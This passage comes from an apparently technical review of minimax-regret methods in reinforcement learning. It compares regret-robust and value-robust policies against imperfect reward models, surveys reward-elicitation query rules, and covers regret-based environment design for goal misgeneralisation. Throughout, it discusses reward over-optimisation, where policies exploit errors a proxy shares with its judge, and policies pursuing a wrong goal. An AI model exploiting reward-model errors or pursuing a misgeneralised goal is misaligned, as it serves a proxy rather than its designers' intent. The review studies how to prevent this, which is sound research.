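Wang and colleagues prove that, for the same δ, the regret-robust policy earns at least as much true reward as the value-robust one whenever the true reward and the proxy rank the responses in the same order. This holds even if the sizes of the proxy's scores are wrong.

The proof compares how much probability each policy gives to the top-ranked responses. The regret-robust policy never gives a lower-ranked response more probability than a higher-ranked one. The value-robust policy gives equal probability to every response in a top group, and that group is at least as large as the set of responses the regret-robust policy uses. So for every j, the regret-robust policy is at least as likely as the value-robust policy to give one of the j best responses. In the example, the regret-robust policy gives the best response 75% of the time, compared with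 50% for the value-robust policy, and both always give one of the best two.

The theorem is a weak argument for regret, however, because when the ranking is correct, the designers don't need to hedge and would do best to give the top-scoring response every time. The theorem shows only that regret-robustness gives up less performance than maximizing worst-case value when caution turns out to be unnecessary.

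The order can also be wrong. The table gives the true value of each policy in the example under four rewards within the budget of δ = 2.

| True rewards | Top response only | Regret-robust | Value-robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | 3 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| 5, 2, 0 | 5 | 4.25 | 3.5 |
| 3, 4, 0 | 3 | 3.25 | 3.5 |
| 2, 3, 0 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.5 |

In the last two rows, the second response is really the better one, and the value-robust policy beats the regret-robust one. The regret-robust policy here happens to be halfway between the other two, so it is never the best or the worst of the three. It loses at most 0.75 compared with the best response, whereas the value-robust policy loses 1.5 in the second row.

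Wrong rankings are also the cases that matter most for over-optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, a proxy that ranked every response correctly would always pick the best of the n, so the gold score could never fall as n grew. The decline Gao and colleagues measured means the proxy misranks some of the highest-scoring responses, where the theorem does not apply.

### Absolute and relative coverage

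In a second comparison, Wang and colleagues account for some kinds of response being more common than others in the reward model's training data. Let μ(y) be the share of response y in that data. They now limit the average error, weighted by μ, to ε, so the score of a rare response can be much further off than the score of a common one.

The worst-case value of a policy becomes its proxy value minus ε·C(π), where

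C(π) = max over y of π(y)/μ(y)

This coefficient measures absolute coverage and is large if the policy often gives a response that the data rarely contain. When there are many prompts, the largest coefficient across them is used. The comparison includes only policies within a fixed distance of the initial one. If π* is the best of these under the true reward, the value-robust policy's regret is at most 2ε·C(π*).

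For the regret-robust policy, the limit depends on relative coverage. It is 2ε times the largest value of

max over y of |β(y) − π*(y)|/μ(y)

over all rivals β that would be optimal under some plausible reward. Exposure that the policies share cancels out. Suppose one response makes up 0.1% of the data, and every policy under consideration gives it between 9% and 11% of the time. It contributes up to 110 to the absolute coefficient but at most 20 to the relative one.

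The comparison can also favour value-robustness. If π* gives only well-covered responses, its absolute coefficient may be about 2. But if some plausible reward favours a policy that gives the rare response half the time, the relative coefficient is at least 500. The restriction to nearby policies matters because the regret bound is tighter when the competing policies are similar. Both results are upper limits on regret, so a tighter bound does not prove that the policy performs better.

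### From the rule to a training algorithm

Nobody can list every response to a prompt, so Wang and colleagues implement the rule as a small change to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response's score with its group's average. In their experiments, a frozen copy of the current policy generates each group of 16 responses. Training then raises the probability of responses that score above the average and lowers the probability of the others. A response stops contributing once its probability has moved 20% in the intended direction from its value under the frozen copy.

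GRPO simplifies proximal policy optimisation (PPO) by comparing responses within a group instead of training a second network to predict the expected reward.

Apart from a constant, minimising the maximum regret means maximising

Σ πₖ·rₖ − max over k of (rₖ − δπₖ)

Increasing πₖ raises this objective at a rate of rₖ, plus δ if response k has the largest value of rₖ − δπₖ. The training algorithm therefore only has to add a bonus of δ to that response's score. In the example, a policy of (0.9, 0.1, 0) gives rₖ − δπₖ values of 1.2, 1.8 and 0, so the second response gets the bonus. Its score becomes 4, compared with 3 for the first response, and training raises its probability until it reaches 25%.

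The response that should get the bonus may not be among the 16 sampled, so the main version of the algorithm replaces the maximum with a soft maximum, which divides the bonus among responses in proportion to exp((rₖ − δπₖ)/τ). A smaller τ concentrates the bonus on fewer responses but makes the shares harder to estimate from a sample. The probability of a whole response is extremely small, so the algorithm rescales the 16 probabilities to add up to one and shrinks the budget to match.

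The budget can grow during training. A standard inequality bounds the proxy's average error under the current policy by a multiple of that policy's KL divergence from the initial policy, plus a constant that depends only on the proxy's errors under the initial policy. Wang and colleagues use this bound to justify raising the budget in proportion to the divergence. In their method, a policy that drifts further hedges more but is not penalized for the drift.

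### The benchmark

The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, and the prompts came from Anthropic's public data set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model with 184 million parameters served as the proxy. A separate, larger reward model served as the judge and was not used in the policy updates. Each method trained the policy for 300 updates, with five random seeds.

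The comparison included two ensembles of reward models, one using the models' average score and the other subtracting a penalty when the models disagree. It also included BSPO, which discourages responses unlike those in the data, and InfoRM, which adds a penalty computed by a second reward model. The table gives the highest gain over the initial policy, measured by the judge's scores, and the proxy gain and KL divergence at that point.

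| Method | Judge's gain | Proxy gain | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-robust, soft maximum and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret-robust, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble with disagreement penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
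| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 44.7 |
| Value-robust | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

The best regret-robust version scored 0.16 higher than GRPO and 0.64 higher than the value-robust version. If the judge's scores follow the usual logistic rule for reward models, the judge would prefer a response with a 0.16 lead about 54% of the time and one with a 0.64 lead about 65% of the time. The simpler regret-robust version, which lacks the soft maximum and the growing budget, did worse than both GRPO and PPO, so the regret criterion alone did not beat ordinary training.

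Wang and colleagues attribute the value-robust result to excessive pessimism, but the other columns don't fit that explanation well. An overly cautious policy should have earned less proxy reward or stayed closer to the initial model. The value-robust policy matched the best regret-robust one on both measures, but its responses did worse with the judge.

They repeated the comparison with two other proxies. The main proxy agreed with the judge on 85.7% of response pairs. With a proxy that agreed on only 73.6%, over-optimisation was worse and the methods differed more. With one that agreed on 95.2%, most of the methods performed similarly, as expected when the proxy has little error to guard against.

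### How fair the comparison was

Wang and colleagues tuned the regret-robust method far more than the value-robust one. According to the appendix, they tried about 40 combinations of fixed or growing budgets, hard or soft bonuses, and values of τ. The best setting multiplies the divergence by 10, the largest multiplier they tried. The value-robust method used a fixed budget, and the appendix reports no search over its size. The result therefore shows only that one value-robust method did badly with no reported tuning. The closest comparison in the table uses the simpler regret-robust version, which still led by 0.38, but the search included that version too.

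Besides providing the final scores, the judge was used in ways that are unavailable to designers who never observe the true reward. It labelled the 20,000 pairs used to fine-tune the main proxy. The designers' recipe sets the starting budget by comparing the proxy with the judge on a pilot sample, and tunes the other settings using the judge's scores on held-out prompts. Reporting the peak also assumes that someone can see the judge's scores and stop training at the right moment.

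The judge is also an imperfect substitute for people. It predicts human choices with 75.16% accuracy on validation data from the same set of conversations, according to its model card, Hugging Face's *Reward model based deberta-v3-large-tasksource-nli*. The most accurate of the three proxies scored 69.25% on that measure, yet agreed with the judge on 95.2% of pairs in the benchmark. The percentages come from different pairs, and human choices are inconsistent, but such close agreement suggests that the two models share some errors. The benchmark cannot detect a policy that exploits any errors they share.

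The ensembles were also at a disadvantage because their five members were small networks, including MiniLM and DistilBERT, while the other methods used a larger proxy. In earlier experiments that Hahami and colleagues review, cautious ensembles reduced reward hacking, so their poor results here may be due more to these members than to the approach. No method had a KL penalty, so the benchmark does not show whether the regret bonus would improve on the penalty that most designers already use.

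### Hedging over all possible texts

With three responses, moving towards the uniform distribution makes the runner-up more likely to be chosen. But a language model chooses among all possible texts, nearly all of which are gibberish. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens and responses of up to 128 tokens, as in the benchmark, there are more than 10⁶⁰⁰ possible texts.

The benchmark used a fixed budget of 40 for a group of 16 responses. Undoing the rescaling gives a total budget of 2.5 points for every possible text. Suppose all gibberish has a proxy score of 0 and the best response scores M. If M is below 2.5, the exact rule spreads probability almost evenly over all texts, so the model writes gibberish. If M is above 2.5, hedging against so many texts would lose more than it gains, so the rule gives almost all the probability to the top-scoring response. In both cases, sensible alternatives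 get almost no probability.

The soft maximum doesn't solve this, because it can differ from the true maximum by as much as τ times the logarithm of the number of texts. For τ = 2, that is about 3,000 points, while the proxy gains in the benchmark were below 3.

In practice the algorithm hedges only among the responses it samples, and the current policy rarely writes gibberish. Much of the protection against hedging towards gibberish therefore comes from the sampling, when it should come from the error set. A KL penalty avoids the problem more directly, because it pulls the policy towards the reference policy instead of the uniform distribution.

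Sampling also changes the size of the bonus. When two sampled responses have equal scores, the soft formula distributes the whole bonus budget if they are equally likely, but only about 2% of it if one is 99 times as likely as the other. Whole responses often differ in likelihood by far more. If the average token in one 100-token response is 10% more probable than in another, the whole response is about 14,000 times as likely. With differences this large, the formula as written would give very small bonuses, and training would stay close to ordinary GRPO.

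### Pessimism that depends on the response

Value-robustness can do much better when the designers know which scores to distrust. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a network to reproduce some of a reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network's error is larger on unusual responses, so they subtracted a multiple of that error from the proxy score and used the result for best-of-n sampling. This amounts to planning with a lower bound on each response's reward.

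They judged responses by whether the final answer was correct, so the evaluation didn't depend on a reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy with the unadjusted proxy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512. In a separate test, accuracy at n = 512 was 72.5% with a penalty weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8, so testing a single untuned weight could easily have made the method look useless.

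Much of the improvement came from avoiding unusual responses. Choosing the most typical response and ignoring its proxy score was correct 80.3% of the time on GSM8K, and on two other sets of problems it did better than combining typicality with the proxy score. This strategy suits questions that a model's typical answer often gets right, but would be less useful where the best response is unusual.

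Wang and colleagues' main error set gives every response the same potential for error, so neither of their robust policies can use information about which responses are more prone to error. The choice of error set may matter as much as the choice between worst-case value and regret.

### The same dispute outside language models

Minimizing regret does not always make a decision more cautious. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) considers a newsvendor who buys papers at 0.1 and sells them at 2, without knowing the exact distribution of demand. The table compares the order based on the estimated distribution with the two robust choices.

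| Choice | Papers ordered | Worst-case profit | Best-case profit | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the estimate | 116.60 | 167.36 | 206.07 | 6.04 |
| Value-robust | 111.54 | 167.57 | 204.53 | 8.79 |
| Regret-robust | 125.48 | 166.55 | 206.39 | 3.07 |

Compared with trusting the estimate, the value-robust order raises the worst-case profit by only 0.21 and increases the maximum regret by 2.75. The regret-robust order is the largest of the three because a missed sale costs much more than an unsold paper. Its worst-case profit is the lowest, but only by about 1.

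In *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, Kurtz and van Parys (2026) object that minimising worst-case regret can give up performance in both the predicted case and the worst case. In their example, a hub must be placed to minimise the average squared distance to customers, whose distribution is uncertain. The regret of a location is its squared distance from the customers' true mean, so the regret-robust hub goes in the centre of the set of plausible means. Its average squared distance is larger than the unhedged hub's if the prediction is right, and also in the worst case, however large the prediction error may be. They call such decisions too optimistic because they accept these losses to do better in favourable cases.

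In a revised version of their paper, Fiechtner and Blanchet respond that the right direction depends on the payoffs. When newspapers are expensive to buy, the regret-robust order can become more cautious as uncertainty grows. They also identify problems where hedging does not reduce the maximum regret. If the loss is quadratic and the decision and the uncertain quantities are unconstrained, trusting the estimate minimises the maximum regret, however large the uncertainty.

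The objection does not apply to Wang and colleagues' rule for a single prompt. The rule moves probability from the top response to another one only if their scores differ by at most δ. Each unit of probability moved lowers the expected proxy reward by at most δ and reduces the loss a value adversary can cause by δ, so the worst-case value never falls below that of always giving the top response. In the example with scores of 3, 2 and 0, the rule raises the worst-case value from 1 to 1.25, while the value-robust policy reaches 1.5.

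Kurtz and van Parys propose a criterion for designers who don't know how large the errors are. For each possible error size, it compares a decision's worst-case value with the best worst-case value achievable at that size, and it minimises the largest shortfall. For the three responses with error budgets from 0 to 2, it selects (0.75, 0.25, 0), the same policy as minimax regret with δ = 2. This policy's worst-case value is at most 0.25 below the best achievable for each budget in that range.

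## Using regret to decide which questions about the reward to ask

Designers can often shrink the uncertainty set by asking someone about the reward. But answering takes time, and many facts about the reward do not affect which policy is best. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of a state that every policy that might be optimal visits about equally often. Learning that state's reward does not help to choose between those policies.

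If the designers choose a policy with visit frequencies f, and the best alternative under reward r has visit frequencies g, the regret is r·(g − f). A state-action pair's reward therefore affects the regret only to the extent that the two policies visit the pair at different rates. Computing minimax regret produces both f and g, and comparing them indicates which questions about the reward could reduce the regret.

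### Bound queries

Regan and Boutilier use bound queries, which are questions of the form "is r(s, a) at least b?" They set b at the midpoint of the current interval for r(s, a), so either answer halves the interval. Someone who finds the number hard to judge can answer a standard gamble instead. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, it asks whether they prefer the outcome (s, a) for certain or a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability b and the worst otherwise. An answer of "I'm not sure" is also useful, because it places the reward close to b.

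They compare two rules for choosing the pair to ask about. The halve-largest-gap rule picks the pair with the widest interval. The current-solution rule also considers how often the policies visit each pair. If Δ(s, a) is the width of the interval, it picks the pair with the largest value of

max{ f(s, a)·Δ(s, a), g(s, a)·Δ(s, a) }

where f is the minimax-regret policy and g is the adversary's rival policy.

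Suppose an agent acts only once and has three actions.

| Action | Lowest possible reward | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 10 |
| Second | 5 | 9 |
| Third | 0 | 5 |

Under the halve-largest-gap rule, the first question is about the third action because it has the widest interval. This action can never be the best, and no answer about it changes the maximum regret. The minimax-regret policy takes the first action with probability 5/8 and the second with probability 3/8, for a maximum regret of 1.875. Its regret can be this large against either action, so under the current-solution rule, the first question is either whether the first action is worth at least 8 or whether the second is worth at least 7. Either question lowers the maximum regret to 0.83 or 1.5, depending on the answer.

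The current-solution rule is only a heuristic. When R is a box, the interval widths add ½ Σ Δ(s, a)·|g(s, a) − f(s, a)| to the largest regret against a given rival g. The rule uses the larger of the two frequencies instead of their difference, so it can waste a question on a pair that both policies visit often.

### How many questions it took

Regan and Boutilier tested the rules on 20 random MDPs with ten states and five actions, so each had 50 unknown rewards. A simulated user answered according to a hidden true reward. The researchers paired each rule with both minimax regret and maximin, and computed a new policy after every answer.

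With minimax regret and the current-solution rule, maximum regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per unknown reward. The policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50 questions, and the rest served to prove it. After the last question, the total length of the intervals was still 67.8% of its starting value. Always halving the largest gap left only 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. The current-solution rule selected no questions about most pairs and up to eight about a few, enough to shrink an interval to 1/256 of its original width.

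One practical advantage of the halve-largest-gap rule is that it does not use the policy. The current-solution rule requires the designers to solve the minimax-regret problem again between questions, although they could do so only after every few answers.

In the toy data centre, maximum regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered on average about 106 of the 900 state-action pairs (12%). The maximin version of the current-solution rule covered 68% of the pairs. Avoiding unnecessary questions matters here because each answer takes a server so much computation.

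### Beating maximin on its own measure

After the first few questions, the regret-based method also had a higher worst-case value than the maximin methods. This was possible because the methods had asked different questions and so had different uncertainty sets left. A maximin policy is guaranteed the highest worst-case value only among policies compared on the same set. Regan and Boutilier attribute the result to the regret-based questions, which removed more uncertainty from the pairs that mattered most.

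The three-action example shows how maximin can lead designers to ask the wrong questions. Maximin's version of the current-solution rule has no rival policy, so it weights each gap only by the maximin policy's visits. That policy takes the first action, which guarantees 6. Suppose the first action is really worth 6 and the second 9. Every answer about the first action lowers its upper bound but leaves its lower bound at 6, so the policy stays the same and all the questions are about the first action. Under minimax regret, the second action counts as a rival, and within three questions the designers learn that it is worth at least 7. This raises the best available guarantee from 6 to 7.

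Designers who want a guaranteed floor can therefore choose their questions by regret and then deploy the maximin policy for the rewards that remain.

### Wrong answers

The simulated user always answered correctly. If a person answers each question correctly 95% of the time, independently, the chance of 100 correct answers in a row is about 0.6%. A single wrong answer removes the true reward from the set, and the computed maximum regret can then reach zero for a policy that is far from optimal. Repeated halving also moves the threshold closer to the true reward, which makes the questions harder for people to answer. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work, along with questions that are easier to answer than numerical ones.

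### From bounds to comparisons

Comparisons can also settle a choice faster. In the three-action example, asking which of the first two actions the person prefers immediately reduces the maximum regret to zero. However, choosing which comparison to ask for is harder, because the answer adds a constraint that involves many rewards, and *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) notes that its effect on minimax regret is difficult to estimate.

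Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define the ideal question to ask. For each question, the designers work out the smallest worst-case loss they could achieve after each answer, and assume they will get the least helpful answer. They ask the question that guarantees the largest reduction in this loss. In the example, asking about the third action guarantees a reduction of 0, asking whether the first is worth at least 8 guarantees 0.375, and comparing the first two guarantees the full 1.875. Lazzati and Metelli did not test this rule, which requires solving a minimax problem for every answer to every question.

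*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) used regret to choose which robot paths a person should compare. In simulation, this converged faster than choosing questions to reduce uncertainty about the reward's weights, and the comparisons were easier to answer.

Real people answered the questions in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026). Each question showed two sets of six outcomes for the whole transplant system, such as life years gained per donor and survival on the waiting list. Regan and Boutilier had similarly suggested summarising behaviour by counting the events that earn reward. The 26 people who finished the study needed about 40 comparisons on average, ranging from 17 to 74.

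To allow for noise, Zilberstein and colleagues assume that each answer is correct to within a margin δ. If a person whose true weights are w says they prefer outcomes x to outcomes y, this implies only that w·(x − y) ≥ −δ. A wrong answer about two nearly equal options no longer rules out the true weights, but a mistake larger than δ still does.

The researchers then asked each person to make ten more comparisons, chosen at random. The learned weights matched 80% of the answers, excluding those of "too close to call", or 93.6% with a margin of 0.1. Some of the disagreement may come from preferences that a weighted sum cannot express, but there is far too much of it for a method that treats every answer as exact.

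In simulations with six weights, Zilberstein and colleagues' method needed fewer questions to estimate all the weights accurately than one based on minimax regret. This is only weak evidence about which method is better for choosing a single policy. They wanted weights that would remain useful when donor supply or clinical practice changed the available policies. Answers to questions chosen by regret are less reusable. If the first two actions in the example became unavailable, the answers about them would not help the agent choose between the third action and a new one.

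### The value of an unreliable answer

A margin for error in a person's answers has to cover the largest mistake they might make. If designers use probabilities instead, they can learn from answers that are sometimes badly wrong. They can also calculate the value of the information in each answer, which is the expected value of the best policy after hearing the answer minus the expected value of the best policy now.

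In the running example, when r1 has a probability of 60%, the designers would choose A if they could not ask. An answer that is always right is worth 2 points, which is A's expected regret, because it would let them pick the best policy for the true reward. An answer that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.8, because the designers would switch to B if it pointed to r2. An answer that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing. If it pointed to r2, the two rewards would become equally likely and A and B would tie, so switching would gain nothing.

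*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to decide whether an AI assistant should ask its user a question or act. It subtracts a penalty for asking, so in the example an assistant would ask the 80% reliable question only if the penalty were less than 0.8 points. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes models that assign each annotator a separate reliability, so that designers can choose the question and the person to answer it together.

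Many methods measure how informative an answer is instead of how valuable it is. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) measures information about the proportion of patients for whom treatment is preferable, which determines both the best policy and its regret. It picks the comparison from which the designers should learn the most about this proportion. An answer can still be informative without being valuable, as with the 60% reliable answer.

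Choosing demonstrations to reduce regret does not always work better than choosing them to learn the reward. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares rules for requesting demonstrations. In a grid world with only two possible starting states, a rule focused on regret reached zero true regret by step 50, while a rule focused on learning the reward was slower. The two did about equally well in another grid world where the agent could start anywhere, because such an agent needs to know the rewards in almost every state.

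### When a model predicts the reward

*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) applies the same principle to learned reward models. The designer has a fixed set of recorded steps without rewards and can have only a few of them labeled. A reward model trained on those labels fills in the rest with estimates that, with high probability, never exceed the true reward.

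The learned policy is then worth at least as much as the model predicts. Its loss compared with the truly optimal policy is therefore at most the amount by which the model underrates the optimal policy, plus the amount by which the learned policy falls short of the best policy under the model. Zhang and colleagues bound the second amount by a quantity that depends on the recorded steps but not on which of them have labels. The first amount depends on the model's uncertainty only in places the optimal policy visits.

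Nobody knows in advance which states the optimal policy will visit, so the SURE method estimates which recorded steps lead towards states that currently look valuable, and multiplies this estimate by a measure of the model's uncertainty. The current-solution rule similarly multiplies visit frequencies by the width of an interval. The table shows the percentage of states that needed labels to reach 95% of the performance achieved with every state labelled.

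| Rule for choosing labels | Large maze | Simulated running robot |
|---|---|---|
| SURE | 0.15% | 0.71% |
| Uncertainty only | 2.79% | 2.49% |
| Estimated usefulness only | 2.51% | 4.10% |
| Random | 2.88% | 7.06% |

For the robot, 0.71% is still about 1,400 labels, and each was an exact number from the simulator. The method is better suited to rewards that come from a simulation or laboratory test than to rewards that a person has to judge.

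In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested several rules for choosing which two language model responses to compare. A pool of 30 models wrote the responses, and another model judged them. The researchers used the comparisons to fine-tune one model directly and to train a separate reward model. The table gives the gains in benchmark score over the starting model.

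| Rule for choosing the pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Low regret (double Thompson sampling) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Low regret (MaxMinLCB) | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Both low-regret rules did worse than random choice. They minimise regret in the online-learning sense, which counts a loss whenever the rule selects a weak response for comparison, so they tend to pair two strong responses. The model learns little from the small difference between them. Designers who are only collecting data lose nothing by showing a weak response. The experiment did not test questions chosen to reduce the final policy's worst-case regret.

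The evidence on close comparisons is mixed. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends asking about near-ties because they are the most ambiguous, and reports that this produces more accurate reward models. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, pairs with a large gap in quality worked better for both purposes. Their results also depended on the training algorithm. Random choice and double Thompson sampling did much better than before when used with two alternative fine-tuning methods, but only with large data sets.

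## Rare situations and the wrong goal

Training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal even when the reward function is correct. This can happen when two goals lead to the same behaviour in nearly every training situation, because the policy then earns almost the same reward whichever goal it pursues.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The reward function gives 1 point for reaching the cheese, which is exactly what the designers want. But in almost every training maze the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a mouse that has learned "go to the corner" gets nearly as much reward as one that has learned "go to the cheese". When the cheese is elsewhere, the corner-seeking mouse still navigates skilfully, but to the empty corner. Researchers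 call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the policy keeps its skills in new situations but uses them for the wrong goal.

### Levels that reveal the goal

A level is one complete configuration of the environment. For the mouse, it fixes the walls, the starting position and the position of the cheese. If every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal on a level is also optimal for the right one, training on that level can never correct the mouse. This is true of any maze with the cheese in the corner.

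Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level "distinguishing", by a margin C, if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal falls more than C short of the best value under the right goal. Most mazes with the cheese away from the corner are distinguishing, but not those where walls cut the cheese off completely, because then every policy earns nothing.

### Average reward and maximum regret

Suppose every policy's value lies between 0 and 1, and revealing levels make up a share α of training. The corner-seeking mouse loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on the revealing ones, so its average value is at most α below the optimum. Training only gets within some error ε of the optimum. If α is no larger than ε, the corner-seeking mouse counts as near-optimal.

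Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, after deployment, such a policy can fall short of the best value by more than βC if a share β of the deployment levels reveal the goal by a margin C. With α = 1%, ε = 2%, β = 90% and C = 0.5, a policy within 0.01 of the best value in training can be more than 0.45 below it after deployment. The theorem shows only that training could return this policy. Whether it does depends on which behaviours are easiest to learn with the network and algorithm used.

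Minimax regret gives a much stronger guarantee. The reward function now stays fixed, and the adversary chooses the level instead. Against the corner-seeking mouse, it picks mazes with the cheese far from the corner. The mouse can see the whole maze, so a single policy can always take the shortest path to the cheese, which makes the smallest possible maximum regret zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in every level, so it is within ε of optimal on any mix of levels, however rare the revealing levels were in training. If the adversary only finds levels whose regret is within η of the maximum, the bound becomes ε + η.

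Low average regret constrains the policy much less. If a fraction α of the training levels are revealing, an average regret of ε over all the training levels allows an average regret of up to ε/α on the revealing ones. With ε = 0.02, that limit is 0.2 if a tenth of the levels are revealing, and there is no limit if only one in a hundred is.

This case is easier for minimax regret than the example with policies A, B and C, where even the best mixture had a regret of 2.5. The agent in that example had to compromise because it could not observe which reward was true, whereas the mouse can see where the cheese is.

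### Why worst-case value fails here

An adversary that minimises the mouse's value can wall off the cheese, so that every policy earns zero, without exposing the mouse's wrong goal. If the set of levels contains one such maze, every policy has the same worst-case value, and maximin does not distinguish a cheese-seeking mouse from a corner-seeking one. Every policy has zero regret in an unsolvable maze, because no other policy would have done better.

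For most of the training mixes in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, about 80% of the mazes that adversaries of this kind stocked for training were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The resulting policies did badly even on ordinary mazes, probably because they rarely received any reward to learn from.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives a condition under which minimax regret is guaranteed to avoid this failure. Every outcome must be a success or a failure, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be wider than the range of values within either class. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, the minimax-regret policy does too, because failing a solvable level would produce more regret than any slow success.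 The mouse example meets this condition. With γ = 0.999 and at most 128 steps, a success is worth between 0.88 and 1 and a failure is worth 0, so the gap is 0.88 and the widest range is 0.12.

### Letting regret choose the levels

Dennis and colleagues call the automatic choice of training levels unsupervised environment design. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks together. An adversary builds levels, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, play them. The protagonist is the agent the designers want. PAIRED estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this difference, and the protagonist learns to lower it.

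The adversary gets no reward for an unsolvable level, since both agents fail. If agents earn more reward for faster solutions, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest level that the protagonist still fails, so the levels get harder as the protagonist improves. On a hand-designed labyrinth that the agents had never seen, protagonists trained this way reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a value-minimising adversary and 0% for agents trained on random levels.

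But training a network to build good levels is difficult. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that, in a car-racing task, PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist. They recommend selecting levels instead of building them. Their method samples random levels, estimates the policy's regret on each, keeps those with the highest estimates in a buffer, and trains the policy only on levels from that buffer.

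Training on the experience from the random levels, instead of discarding it, can weaken the guarantee. Jiang and colleagues prove that if a share q of training uses random levels, the policy's maximum regret can exceed the minimum possible by up to 2q times the range of possible values. For values between 0 and 1 and q = 10%, that is 0.2. Like PAIRED's guarantee, this result assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the policy nor the adversary can gain by changing, but training is not guaranteed to reach one.

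Replay can only reuse levels that random sampling has already found. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) adds a way to make new ones. Its method, ACCEL, takes levels from the buffer, makes a few small random edits such as adding or removing a wall, and keeps the edited level if its estimated regret is high. This works if similar levels have similar regret, because one rare level on which the policy fails can then yield many variants.

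### How often the mouse learned the right goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training, replay and ACCEL in three kinds of maze. Ordinary training sampled levels from a fixed mix and maximised the average return. The researchers varied the share of revealing levels in the mix from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They then tested each policy on revealing levels.

| Environment | Right goal | Wrong goal | Revealing levels ordinary training needed |
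|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys for their own sake | About 10% |

In the third environment, opening a chest uses up a key. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was usually sensible. The levels that could reveal a wrong goal had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a policy that kept collecting keys wasted time.

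The policies that did badly on revealing mazes could navigate but had learned the wrong goal. They still did well on ordinary mazes, and on the revealing ones they reached the corner or the dish instead of the cheese.

With exact regret, ACCEL learned the right goal in all three environments at every positive share of revealing levels tested, the smallest being one in 100,000. The researchers could calculate exact regret because they could solve each level by computer. For keys and chests, this meant checking 21,600 possible collection orders per level.

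The best possible return is usually unknown, so the experiments also used an estimate of regret, the highest return ever achieved on a level minus the current policy's average return. Even with this estimate, replay and ACCEL both succeeded in the corner task when 1% of levels were revealing. In keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

The likely reason is that a policy rarely opens all the chests by luck when there are only three. Suppose it opens one chest in a revealing level and has never done better there. Its estimated regret is 0, but its true regret is 2, ignoring discounting. In a level with ten chests, it opens two on average and has once opened three, the most that the level's three keys allow, so the estimate is 1. The adversary therefore keeps the ten-chest level, where the policy has less to learn, and ACCEL fills the buffer with variants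 of it.

Replay and ACCEL took about twice as long to run as ordinary training because they also had to score levels that they did not train on. But ordinary training did not always catch up when given more time. In the dish task, 1,500 million steps of ordinary training fixed the problem when 0.1% of levels were revealing. When fewer levels were revealing, it still did worse than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million steps.

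The thresholds also depend on details of the experiment. In the dish task, the researchers encoded the dish's position six times in the policy's input and the cheese's only once, to make the wrong goal easier to learn. When they encoded each position once, even ordinary training was fairly robust with a small share of revealing levels. So 1% and 10% are not general estimates of the share a designer needs.

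When the mix contained no levels that revealed the wrong goal, there were none for replay to find. ACCEL could still succeed if its edits could move the cheese, which they couldn't in the main version. The designers don't have to know about the wrong goal in advance, but their level generator must be able to produce a level that exposes it.

### Estimating regret when nobody knows the best return

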